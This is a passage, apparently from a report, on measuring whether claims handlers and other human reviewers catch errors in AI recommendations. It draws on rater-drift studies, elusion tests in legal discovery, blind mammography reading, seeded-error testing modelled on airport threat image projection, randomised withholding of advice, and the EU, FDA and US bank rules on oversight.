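A claims office can do the same with old files, but it has to choose them carefully. Suppose handlers refuse 20% of claims and are slightly inconsistent, but haven't drifted. If they decided 1,000 random old claims again, perhaps 20 of the 200 refusals would become payments and 20 of the 800 payments would become refusals, so the totals would stay the same. Now suppose the office instead picks 200 old refusals and 200 old payments, to have plenty of both. About 20 refusals become payments, but only about five payments become refusals. Handlers seem to have become more lenient, with a p-value of about 0.003 on McNemar's test, but only because refusals make up half the sample instead of 20%.

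Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, analyse this problem for ETS, the American testing organisation. They illustrate how the choice of scripts alone can make raters appear more lenient, more severe or unchanged. They add that the same problem arises when comparing an automated scoring engine with a revised version.

One remedy is to weight each old refusal by 0.4 and each old payment by 1.6. This restores the original proportions, and the changes balance again, with eight in each direction. But *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) warns that reweighting corrects only the expected value of the statistics, so the usual significance tests may still be wrong.

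Donoghue and Sgammato's preferred remedy is to group scripts by the mark they first received. Within each group, they compare the marks second raters gave at the time with the marks current raters give, then combine the results across groups. In their simulations, only this kind of analysis was effective. A claims office that collects two blind judgements in every cycle already has the baseline for this comparison.

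Drift among trained raters can be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others, but the cumulative effect on students was less than one point on scales of 432 to 582 points. This is a scoring company's summary of its own research. The result offers only limited reassurance to a claims office, because a claimant gets one decision, without the many combined marks that let small shifts cancel out in a test score.

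### Sampling discarded documents in legal discovery

Before a trial, each side may have to search its files and hand over the documents relevant to the case. In technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents, people read the highest-ranked ones, and their decisions train the software further. When the reviewers are finding few relevant documents, they stop and leave the rest unread. The main measure of success is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the process found.

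A common check, called an elusion test, draws a random sample from the unread documents only. It assumes that the human reviewers were right about everything they read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* shows what can go wrong with an invented collection of five million documents:

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
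| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

The elusion test gives a recall of 76%, because it counts all 250,000 documents marked relevant as found and only the estimated 80,000 unread relevant documents as missed. Sampling all three groups gives a recall of 37% (225,000 out of 605,000). Reviewers had read and wrongly rejected most of the missed documents.

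The sample sizes come from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), an order of the United States District Court, N.D. Illinois. The order requires the party to mix the three samples into one set of 3,000 documents, without showing where each document came from or how it had been marked. A lawyer who knows the case then judges them all, and the party weights each group by its size. Under the order, recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the importance of the missed documents also matters. A claims office could copy this procedure almost unchanged, using claims paid automatically, claims paid by handlers and claims refused by handlers as the three groups.

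Real cases show similar gaps. In *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024), ten barristers used two competing tools to search 169,000 documents from an Irish lawsuit over a failed insurer. An independent reviewer then blindly judged a sample that included both documents the barristers had reviewed and documents they hadn't read. Elusion tests, which the provider of one tool recommends, gave inconsistent and improbably high estimates for that tool. In one instance that ACEDS cites, the elusion test gave an estimate of 91%, while the fuller sample gave 55%.

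Two of the researchers had developed the competing tool, and the ACEDS article's author has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks. These interests don't affect the arithmetic, and at least one court has accepted the argument. In 2025, a federal judge in a lawsuit over insulin prices rejected a defendant's plan for an elusion test and ordered the Broiler Chicken procedure instead.

The newest example is a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, discussed in Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*. A team of 24 reviewers and a generative AI tool separately searched 45,004 documents from an opioid archive. The team's elusion test reported 100% recall, but when an expert blindly judged 1,000 documents drawn from the whole collection, the team's recall was 64% and the AI's was 88%. The expert found only 73 relevant documents, so the 64% has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is too small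 to explain the gap from 100%.

In technology-assisted document review, the same human decisions often train the software, determine when to stop and help grade the result. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that an estimate of recall is valid only if the judgements behind it are independent of the process under test. They propose building blind judgements into the work from the start. A claims office could set aside a random share of claims each week for blind judgement, before anyone knows whether the update has caused trouble.

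### Independent double reading in breast screening

In many European screening programmes, two readers examine every mammogram, and a third reader or a group settles disagreements. Some centres hide the first reader's opinion from the second and others don't, so comparing them gives evidence about how much hiding it matters in everyday work.

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1,119,191 women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the first opinion was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, seeing that opinion made no difference to how often the second reader agreed. Second readers were following positive findings, and when they did, the case could skip the arbitration that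 a disagreement would have triggered.

When second readers couldn't see the first reader's opinion, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% when they could, and the cancer detection rate was about the same. But the centres chose their own practice, so they may have differed in other ways. First readers also recalled fewer women at centres where the second reader was blind, even though first readers had no earlier opinion to see under either practice. A separate analysis of six centres that used both practices still found fewer recalls with blind reading.

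Blind review is a weaker safeguard when reviewers can choose to see the first opinion. In north-east Scotland's breast screening service, second readers begin blind but can open the first reader's opinion. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, examined 83,265 cases there and found that second readers agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves. The records didn't show who had looked, so the researchers inferred the influence from this pattern. They found no sign that it harmed the service's results, but they couldn't rule it out. A claims office should lock the recommendation until the judge has submitted an answer, and log every attempt to open it.

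A second independent opinion finds more cases but also produces more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch mammograms. The second reader recalled another 612 women, and 82 of them had cancer. That raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screenings, but also added 530 false alarms.

AI can also serve as an independent reader. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added AI to the normal double reading for 15,356 women in Germany. The radiologists didn't see its scores until the consensus meeting that decided on recalls. The two radiologists flagged 105 of the 115 cancers found, and the AI flagged the other 10, an increase of 9.5%. The AI missed 13 that the radiologists caught. Adding it raised the number of cases for the meeting from 1,403 to 2,264.

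Showing the AI's result at the meeting made sense there, because a biopsy could later settle whether a recalled woman had cancer. A claims office has no equivalent test, so the adjudicator's answer is the standard and the adjudicator has to stay blind as well. Screening also shares a weakness with the elusion test, because women whom every reader clears don't get a biopsy. In the German study, a cancer that all three missed would have counted as a correct negative. A calibration review avoids this by judging a sample of the claims that nobody questioned.

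### Weak points

#### Judges who use the same AI elsewhere

Blind judges may have adopted the model's errors. Suppose the model is wrong on 60 of 1,000 claims, and two judges who have worked with it for a year both make its mistake on the same 12. Because they agree with each other, nobody adjudicates those claims, and the review reports a model error rate of 4.8% instead of 6%. It also understates the error rate of handlers who made the same mistakes.

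The Broiler Chicken order doesn't guard against this, since it allows lawyers who took part in the original review to serve as the blind judge. An office that has relied on one model for years needs at least some judges who haven't, such as experienced handlers from a firm without the tool or former staff who left before the office adopted it. The office should also ask these judges which AI systems they use in other work, and bar AI summaries during the review, because a general assistant may run on the same model.

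External reviewers may know the policy less well and make more mistakes of their own. The office can check this by giving an internal and an external panel the same 200 late-report claims. If the panels differ only where the model typically errs, a plausible explanation is that the internal reviewers have adopted the model's errors. If they differ across all kinds of claims, the external reviewers probably need more training.

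#### Adjudicators who drift

An adjudicator who becomes stricter about late reports will make unchanged handlers look worse. To detect this, the office can mix 100 randomly chosen claims from an earlier review into the new batch and have the adjudicator settle them again. A few reversals in each direction are normal. If 12 answers change from payment to refusal and only two change the other way, the adjudicator's standard has probably changed, since a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

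AI explanations can shift a reviewer's standard within a single review. After the blind stage of the Redgrave study, the researchers showed the expert the AI's reasoning on documents he had marked irrelevant. Out of 151 close calls, he changed 10 to relevant and 6 to borderline. Cameron points out that no second expert checked whether the AI had corrected him or merely persuaded him. No one used AI reasoning to challenge the documents he had marked relevant, so the exercise could only increase the number of relevant documents.

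If an office still wants to use the model's reasoning to find judges' mistakes, it should record each judge's blind answer first, challenge answers that agree with the model as well as those that don't, and report the results from before and after the challenges.

#### Cases that judges recognise as audits

Because the office draws the sample after the live decision, handlers can't treat the sampled claims differently. But the judges know they are taking part in a review. They may spend 20 minutes on a file that a busy handler would finish in eight, so their blind error rate is a poor guide to how handlers would do without the model on an ordinary day. Comparisons over time are still useful if the conditions stay the same. To study behaviour in the normal queue, the office has to plant test cases there.

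Judges may also guess where a file came from. ACEDS lists this as a source of bias in elusion tests, where judges know that every document they see has already been set aside. Mixing the groups, as the Illinois court required, removes that clue. Other clues remain in the file itself, such as a payment reference or a complaint letter. Cooper and colleagues note that even a "blind" second reader could have found the first opinion in the paper notes, though few would have had time to look. Before each cycle, someone who isn't a judge should search a batch of prepared files for such clues.

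#### Cost

Having two judges assess each of 811 claims takes about 540 hours at 20 minutes per judgement, before any adjudication. Detecting a rise from 4% to 6% takes 1,240 hours in each period, which is roughly two and a half full-time staff over a quarter.

To save time, the office can send a second judge every case where the first judge disagrees with the live decision, along with a random selection of the cases where they agree. Reviewing only the disagreements would find many of the first judge's mistakes but miss any that the handler also made, so the estimated error rate would be too low. If the first judge disagrees with 55 of the 811 decisions, the office might add 150 of the other 756 and count each of those about five times. This reduces the total to about 340 hours but widens the margin of error, because each shared mistake found among the 150 counts as about five.

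A small office may be able to collect only 200 or 300 judgements after an update. It would do best to use most of them on claims where the versions disagree and the rest on a random sample of the other claims. Its report should state the smallest change the review could have detected, so that managers don't take a lack of significant findings as proof that nothing changed.

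## Seeded errors and withheld recommendations

Besides reviewing closed claims, an office can test handlers during normal work. It can put recommendations it knows are wrong in the queue and count how many they catch, or it can withhold the recommendation on randomly chosen claims and compare the decisions.

### Threat image projection at airports

The longest-running use of seeded errors is in airport baggage screening. In threat image projection (TIP), the X-ray machine adds a picture of a fictional gun or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. The machine then displays a message that the threat was fictional, so nobody searches the bag for it. Schwaninger and Wales say the principle predates airport screening, citing a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

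*Threat Image Projection*, an archived page from the US Transportation Security Administration, describes daily tests of this kind, which the agency used to evaluate individual officers and plan their training. In the United Kingdom, regulators rely on an outside contractor, QinetiQ, to create the threat items and check the quality of the images that other firms make from them, according to the company's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

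Image quality matters because a screener may notice that a picture looks artificial without recognising the threat. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020) requires that an object inserted into a 3D scan not overlap anything already in the bag and that it show the same scanning artefacts as the real objects around it.

### Seeding a claims queue

TIP adds a threat to the case itself. A claims office would instead leave the facts of the claim alone and show a wrong recommendation beside them:

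1. Choose: the office takes closed claims with settled correct answers on which the current model version makes a wrong recommendation. Its reference set and calibration reviews supply them. Real model errors are better than invented ones because they come with the explanation and confidence score a handler would normally see.
2. Disguise: an assistant changes names, dates and reference numbers so that no handler recognises the file, and leaves everything that affects the answer as it was.
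3. Insert: software adds the claims to the queue at random times and assigns them to random handlers. A hidden flag blocks any payment, letter or entry on a claimant's record.
4. Score: a handler catches the error if her final decision is correct. The office also inserts disguised claims with correct recommendations, to see how often handlers wrongly overturn them. Without these, handlers could learn that any file that looks slightly odd has a wrong recommendation.
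5. Remove: once the handler has decided, the software deletes the claim from the queue. It also keeps the claim out of the override log, the monitoring charts and the training data for later models.

Seeding greatly reduces the work needed to measure how carefully handlers check. A calibration review has to cover nearly 3,200 random claims to find the 254 wrong recommendations needed to detect a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 37.75%, whereas the office can seed 254 directly. But seeds can only test handlers on kinds of error the office already knows about.

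### The prevalence effect

People miss more targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the prevalence effect. They become more inclined to answer "nothing there", which also means they raise fewer false alarms. Researchers have found the effect in radiology and baggage screening.

Adding more people doesn't necessarily help, because they all tend to miss targets when targets are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells, called blasts. When only 10% of the cells were blasts, students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person independently finds a target with probability p, a majority of three finds it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.4 this is 0.352, which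 is lower than the probability that one person finds it.

The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two-thirds of the images needed labels, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third were feedback images, whose correct answers participants saw after responding. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Blasts appeared in 20% of the feedback images for two groups and in 50% for the other two. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability.

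When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts among the images to be labelled and mistook 10–15% of the other cells for blasts. Raising the share of blasts in the feedback images to 50% led them to miss fewer blasts and raise more false alarms, even though blasts were just as rare as before among the images to be labelled.

Epping and colleagues also tried to correct the answers afterwards. They used the feedback images to fit a formula that turns a stated probability, p, into a corrected one, f:

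ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here α makes answers more or less extreme, and β shifts them all towards or away from "blast". For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.8, a stated probability of 35% becomes about 55%, so a missed blast becomes a detected one.

In the 20% group, fitting the formula separately for each participant raised individual misses to nearly 60%. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person had seen too few feedback images for a stable correction. Averaging nine of these corrected answers per image left misses at about 55%, but applying the formula again to the averages reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. With nine yes-or-no answers per image, misses were 28%. The researchers did not test the second correction without the first, so it is unclear whether the first is needed.

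A claims office rarely has nine opinions on one claim, so this correction suits labelling projects better than daily review. The paper's advice on test items is easier to adopt. It recommends a monitoring set in which targets are as common as in real work and a separate training set that can contain more of them.

The participants had no AI advice, so the study doesn't show how strongly rarity affects people who review recommendations. If the effect carries over, an update that makes the model more accurate could lower the catch rate even if no one has become careless. Suppose the model's error rate falls from 8% to 2% and handlers, now seeing few errors, catch 35% of them instead of 50%. The errors they miss still fall from 400 to 130 a month.

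### Why a catch rate can be too high

Seeding many errors may well make handlers more watchful than usual, because wrong recommendations become more common. Adding 1,000 seeded errors to the office's 10,000 monthly claims would raise the share of wrong recommendations in the queue from 8% to 16.4%. Adding only 50 would raise it to 8.5%, but a single month's catch rate would then have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the office would need to pool about five months of results to reach 254 seeded errors.

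Seeds that are too obvious, like the misspelt figures in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, also inflate the catch rate. Suppose handlers catch 80% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones. A seed set split evenly between the two would give a catch rate of 55%, but if only a tenth of the model's real errors are obvious, the true rate is 35%. The office can correct for this by calculating a catch rate for each kind of error and weighting it by that kind's share of the model's real errors.

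Handlers may also recognise some seeds as tests. If they recognise a fifth of the seeds and catch all of those, but only half of the rest, the measured catch rate is 60% instead of 50%. The office can ask handlers to report any claim they believe is a test. If they report a larger share of seeds than of real claims, the office needs to disguise the seeds better.

Comparing two kinds of seed can show whether handlers are especially poor at spotting the model's own errors. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper about software security, proposes dividing the rate at which a checker misses the system's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from elsewhere. If handlers miss 60% of wrong recommendations that the model really made and 40% of those that an experienced colleague invented, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that they miss both equally often.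 A high ratio doesn't prove that the model has influenced handlers, because its real errors may be harder to spot than invented ones. The office could check this by having people who have never used the model judge both sets of claims without recommendations.

#### Renewing seeds after an update

Seeds taken from the old version soon become misleading. In the earlier flip table, the new version corrected 50 of the old version's 80 errors. An office that kept using all 80 as seeds would mostly be testing handlers on mistakes the model no longer makes, and the test would leave out half of the new version's 60 errors.

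Handlers are likely to do better on the errors they know. If the old version also made half of the new version's errors, and handlers catch 60% of those but only 30% of the rest, they catch 45% overall. A test that uses only the old seeds could still show 60%. After each update, the office should therefore add negative flips (cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong) to its seeds and retire errors that the new version has corrected.

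If the office replaces every seed at once, a change in the catch rate could come from the handlers or from the difficulty of the new seeds. The office can separately track the catch rate for errors that both versions of the model make, using new files of the same kind so that nobody sees a claim twice. Ghanem recommends measuring again after every model change, rotating the test items, and keeping them confidential so that nobody can prepare for them.

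### Withholding recommendations at random

Seeded errors reveal how often handlers accept wrong advice, but not what they would have decided without it. To find out, the office can have its software store a recommendation for every claim but show it to handlers for only a random selection of claims. Independent judges later determine the correct answers for a sample of claims with and without a visible recommendation.

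Suppose 5% of final decisions are wrong in June and 6% in July, after an update. If the office randomly withheld recommendations on half of July's claims and found errors in 7% of those, the new version's advice was helping, even though a before-and-after comparison suggests that the update did harm. July was a harder month, perhaps because of a storm or new staff, and random assignment spreads those difficulties evenly over claims with and without recommendations.

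This comparison measures the benefit of showing advice in July. The office needs to run the same experiment before the update to learn whether the update changed that benefit. If showing advice prevented three errors per 100 claims with the old version in June but only one with the new version in July, the new advice may be less useful or handlers may be using it less well. A different mix of claims could also contribute.

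Detecting a small effect requires a large sample. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 6% and 7%, the office would need to know the correct answers for about 9,500 claims in each group. It could get useful results sooner by concentrating on the kinds of claim where the model versions disagree.

#### Judges in Wisconsin

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) studied real first hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release the arrested person without a deposit. A risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, scores the chance that the person will miss court or commit a crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge received the recommendation.

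The correct answer is only partly observable. If a judge requires bail, nobody learns whether the person would have offended after release without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Random assignment still makes it possible to compare how often judges require bail needlessly with and without the tool, because both groups contain, on average, the same share of people who would not offend if released. Each of these people is either released correctly or made to post bail needlessly. If correct releases make up 58% of cases without the tool and 55% with it, needless bail must be three percentage points more common with the tool, even though its rate in either group is unknown.

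In 1,891 first-arrest cases, judges agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when they were shown it. Their error rate, with new criminal activity as the outcome, did not change significantly. Following the recommendation alone would have led to needless bail more often than the judges' decisions did. The data are interim, and the researchers present the results mainly as an illustration of their method.

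The method assumes that a recommendation in one case does not affect decisions in others. Error adoption would break this assumption. If a judge learned the tool's criteria and applied them even when the recommendation was missing, decisions with and without recommendations would drift together, and the experiment would understate the tool's influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make the assumption more plausible, and they cite earlier evidence consistent with it, but a judge can still learn from one person's case and apply the lesson to another's. A claims office worried about adoption should also track handlers' error rate over time on claims where the recommendation is withheld, because a rise in adopted errors would appear there.

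#### Radiologists and an AI more accurate than most of them

In the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They used the average opinion of five experienced specialists as the correct answer.

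The 2019 AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, they moved their estimates closer to them, reducing the average gap by about 18%, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Access to the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

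Based on their statistical model, the researchers attribute the failure to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, though both came from the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist might put the odds of a condition at 3 to 1, and the AI's evidence might also favour it by 3 to 1. The combined odds would be 9 to 1 if the evidence were independent, but should stay near 3 to 1 if both judgments are based on the same ambiguous shadow.

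Because the effect of advice depended on the AI's confidence, a claims office should report it separately for confident and uncertain recommendations.

The experiment also tested whether earlier advice affected later readings. In one part, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' cases four times under different conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. Their estimates moved towards the AI's prediction when it was displayed, but not when they had only seen it in an earlier session. This suggests that they didn't remember the AI's predictions for particular patients, but a radiologist could still learn a general habit from the AI without remembering them.

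### Recording a judgement before the advice appears

An office can collect independent judgements without withholding advice altogether. The handler enters a first decision, the software locks it and shows the recommendation, and the handler confirms or changes her answer. For every claim, the log records her unaided answer, her response to the advice and the final result. If she changes a correct first answer to match a wrong recommendation, the office has direct evidence that she deferred to the model on that claim. If her first answers contain more of the model's typical mistakes after an update, she may be adopting them.

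Agarwal and colleagues used this order in another part of their experiment and point out that the second answer may differ either because the radiologist has seen the AI's prediction or because she has looked at the case twice. For a few claims, an office could separate the two effects by asking for a second look without advice.

Handlers may also become careless with their first answers if they know a recommendation will follow. The office could detect this by comparing first answers with decisions on claims where the recommendation never appears. To limit the extra work, it could require first answers on a random tenth of claims, as long as handlers can't tell in advance which claims will be followed by a recommendation.

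### The hybrid confirmation tree

In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge the case separately, and nobody sees the AI's advice. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The datasets contained more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The researchers paired people's unaided answers to calculate what the tree would have decided. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled results (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

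The tree's advantage depends on the AI usually being right, as it was in 77% of cases here:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the tree compared with AI advice | +10.4 points | −11.9 points |
| After a disagreement, second person in the tree chooses correctly | 71% | 47% |
| After a disagreement, person with AI advice chooses correctly | 34% | 80% |

People who had already formed an opinion mostly kept it, whether the AI was right or wrong. A second person with no earlier opinion often made the same mistake as the AI on hard cases. The tree therefore improves overall accuracy but protects less against the AI's errors, which matter most to an office checking an update.

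The extra accuracy also requires more work. A second person had to judge 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. An office with 10,000 claims a month would need 2,200 to 4,900 further judgements each month. Berger and colleagues suggest using the most skilled people as tiebreakers, since they would see only disputed cases.

An office with accurate handlers would need fewer tiebreaks. In the earlier example, a handler is wrong on 50 of 1,000 claims and the model on 60, with 15 errors in common, so they disagree on 80 claims. If a second handler decides 95% of those correctly, four more errors remain, making 19 in total. If the first handler's errors were unrelated to the model's, the total would be about eight. If handlers adopt more of the model's mistakes, there are fewer disagreements and the procedure looks cheaper, but more wrong answers go through without a second look. The office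 therefore still needs to judge a random sample of the claims on which the handler and the model agree.

No one in these datasets worked in a live tree. A real tiebreaker would know that the case was disputed and might treat it differently from the people whose unaided answers the researchers used. The office should at least hide from the tiebreaker which answer came from the model.

### Fairness to claimants and handlers

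Seeding errors in closed claims rather than live ones prevents a software fault from turning an error the handler missed into a real refusal. At eight minutes each, 254 seeded claims still take about 34 hours of handlers' time away from people with live claims. The files may also contain medical or financial details, so the assistant who disguises them should remove everything the decision doesn't require.

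Claimants in the group without recommendations face more errors if the advice is good, and those in the other group face more if it is bad. An experiment is easiest to justify when the office doesn't know whether the advice is good, as after an update. To protect both groups, the office can have a second person check any decision that differs from the stored recommendation before the letter goes out, and still use the handler's original decision in the experiment. The second check won't catch errors that the handler and the model share, so the office should leave out claims where a mistake could do severe and irreversible harm. The results then won't apply to those claims.

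It is only fair that handlers know they are being tested, though they can't know which files are tests. Airport screeners are tested in the same way. Announcing the programme may make handlers more careful for a while, so the office should wait a few weeks before treating the catch rate as typical. If handlers become so suspicious that they overturn correct recommendations, the office will see this in their decisions on the seeded claims with correct recommendations.

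Individual scores are unreliable when they are based on few seeded errors. A handler who catches half of all seeded errors in the long run has a 13% chance of catching seven or fewer out of 20, so in a team of 100 equally good handlers, about 13 would appear to be failing. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling enough results for each person, drawing test items from a large, representative library, and allowing for each item's difficulty. Handlers should also be able to challenge a score, because the office's answer key may be wrong.

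## Legal duties and what to do when a check fails

When a model fails a calibration review, or handlers miss too many seeded errors, the office has to decide what to do about the model, the handlers and the decisions already sent out. The law settles only part of this. Most current rules concern the model's outputs, and a few concern reviewers' training and authority. None of the rules described here requires anyone to measure whether reviewers have adopted the model's errors.

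### The EU AI Act

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 covers human oversight. Under paragraph 4(b), the provider must supply the system so that reviewers can stay aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much. Other parts of the paragraph require that reviewers be able to notice unexpected performance and override the output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the article in full.

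Paragraph 4(b) therefore covers reviewers, but it concerns only their awareness. A provider might argue that a short training module satisfies it, and it doesn't require anyone to count how many wrong recommendations reviewers accept. It also covers only reliance on an output. A handler who refuses a late-report claim when no recommendation is displayed isn't relying on one, so error adoption appears to fall outside the wording.

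Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to believe that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

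Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data, some of it from deployers, on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include Article 14, so a regulator could expect a provider to look at how reviewers use the system. But Article 72 mentions only the system's performance, so a provider that tracked only accuracy could claim to have complied.

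None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. For insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so a model that recommends whether to pay vehicle and theft claims is probably not high-risk under the Act.

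### US medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without a new application.

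The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts. The first lists the specific changes, for example retraining a mammography AI on images from another brand of machine. The second is a protocol that covers the data, the retraining, the tests each new version must pass and how the update reaches users. The third assesses the benefits and risks. The device must keep its intended use, so a maker couldn't use a plan to turn a tool for detecting breast cancer into one for choosing treatment.

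The guidance recommends that the protocol also describe how the maker will monitor performance in real use. The statute lets the FDA require performance standards for the changes, and require notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. A change that departs from the authorised plan may need a new application.

These plans deal with the model's outputs. Makers may have to tell users about an update, but a plan doesn't oblige a hospital to check whether its radiologists judge images differently afterwards. A plan also covers only changes to the device itself. The recall rate of Mia, the mammography AI in the Scottish study, jumped after what was probably an upgrade to the X-ray machines, and only monitoring would have revealed the change.

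### US banks

On 17 April 2026, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, which many descriptions of model governance still cite. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

The new guidance describes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened, and ongoing monitoring, which checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. Both apply to models bought from vendors, even if the vendor withholds the code. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law.

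The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents in a footnote, so it covers a bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not a language model that makes recommendations on the same loans. It also doesn't address changes in the staff who use a model's outputs.

In November, the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework for its examiners that mainly concerns generative AI and agents. It creates no new requirements for banks. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that a single validation may not be enough when updates, prompts or a vendor's changes alter a system's behaviour. The OCC also directs examiners to consider whether staff have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene.

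That comes closer to reviewers' behaviour than the April guidance does, but a bank could still show that its staff can intervene without showing that they do so when they should. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) suggests that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether oversight was effective. Such records are weak evidence without correct answers to compare them with. In the opening example of the claims office, an agreement rate of 96% was compatible with either 98 fewer or 98 more wrong decisions a month.

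### Checklists and empirical tests of oversight

An auditor could check human oversight with a list of questions, such as whether reviewers have been trained and told about over-reliance, and whether the system has a stop button. Langer and colleagues contrast this with an empirical test, in which reviewers work with the system for a set time and the auditor measures how many faulty outputs they notice and correctly override.

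A checklist takes little effort, but an office can tick every item while its handlers accept half of the model's errors. An empirical test measures whether handlers catch those errors, but it takes time and expertise, and a result from one task may not hold for another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the test, for example after each model update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, because an organisation can always justify its choices afterwards.

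They suggest combining the checklist with an empirical test, which would be used where the checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. The weakness of this plan is that a checklist can give a clear but wrong result. Cost is a weaker objection to empirical testing in an office that already seeds errors and runs blind reviews, because it already does most of what the test requires. If the office writes down the catch rate it requires before it measures anything, it can also avoid justifying its results afterwards.

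A recent trial supports testing. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study from *npj Digital Medicine* in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly. This was a laboratory task, and 38% of the participants were still in training. But the AI's decline was much more abrupt than most failures in practice, which should have made it easier to notice. An office shouldn't assume that reviewers will report a failing model just because they have the right to override it.

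Few sound figures exist on how many organisations check their deployed systems. Using a 2023 survey of American hospitals, Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) found that 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. A hospital may evaluate a model only once, so the share that does so after every update may be much lower.

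### Limits set before the release

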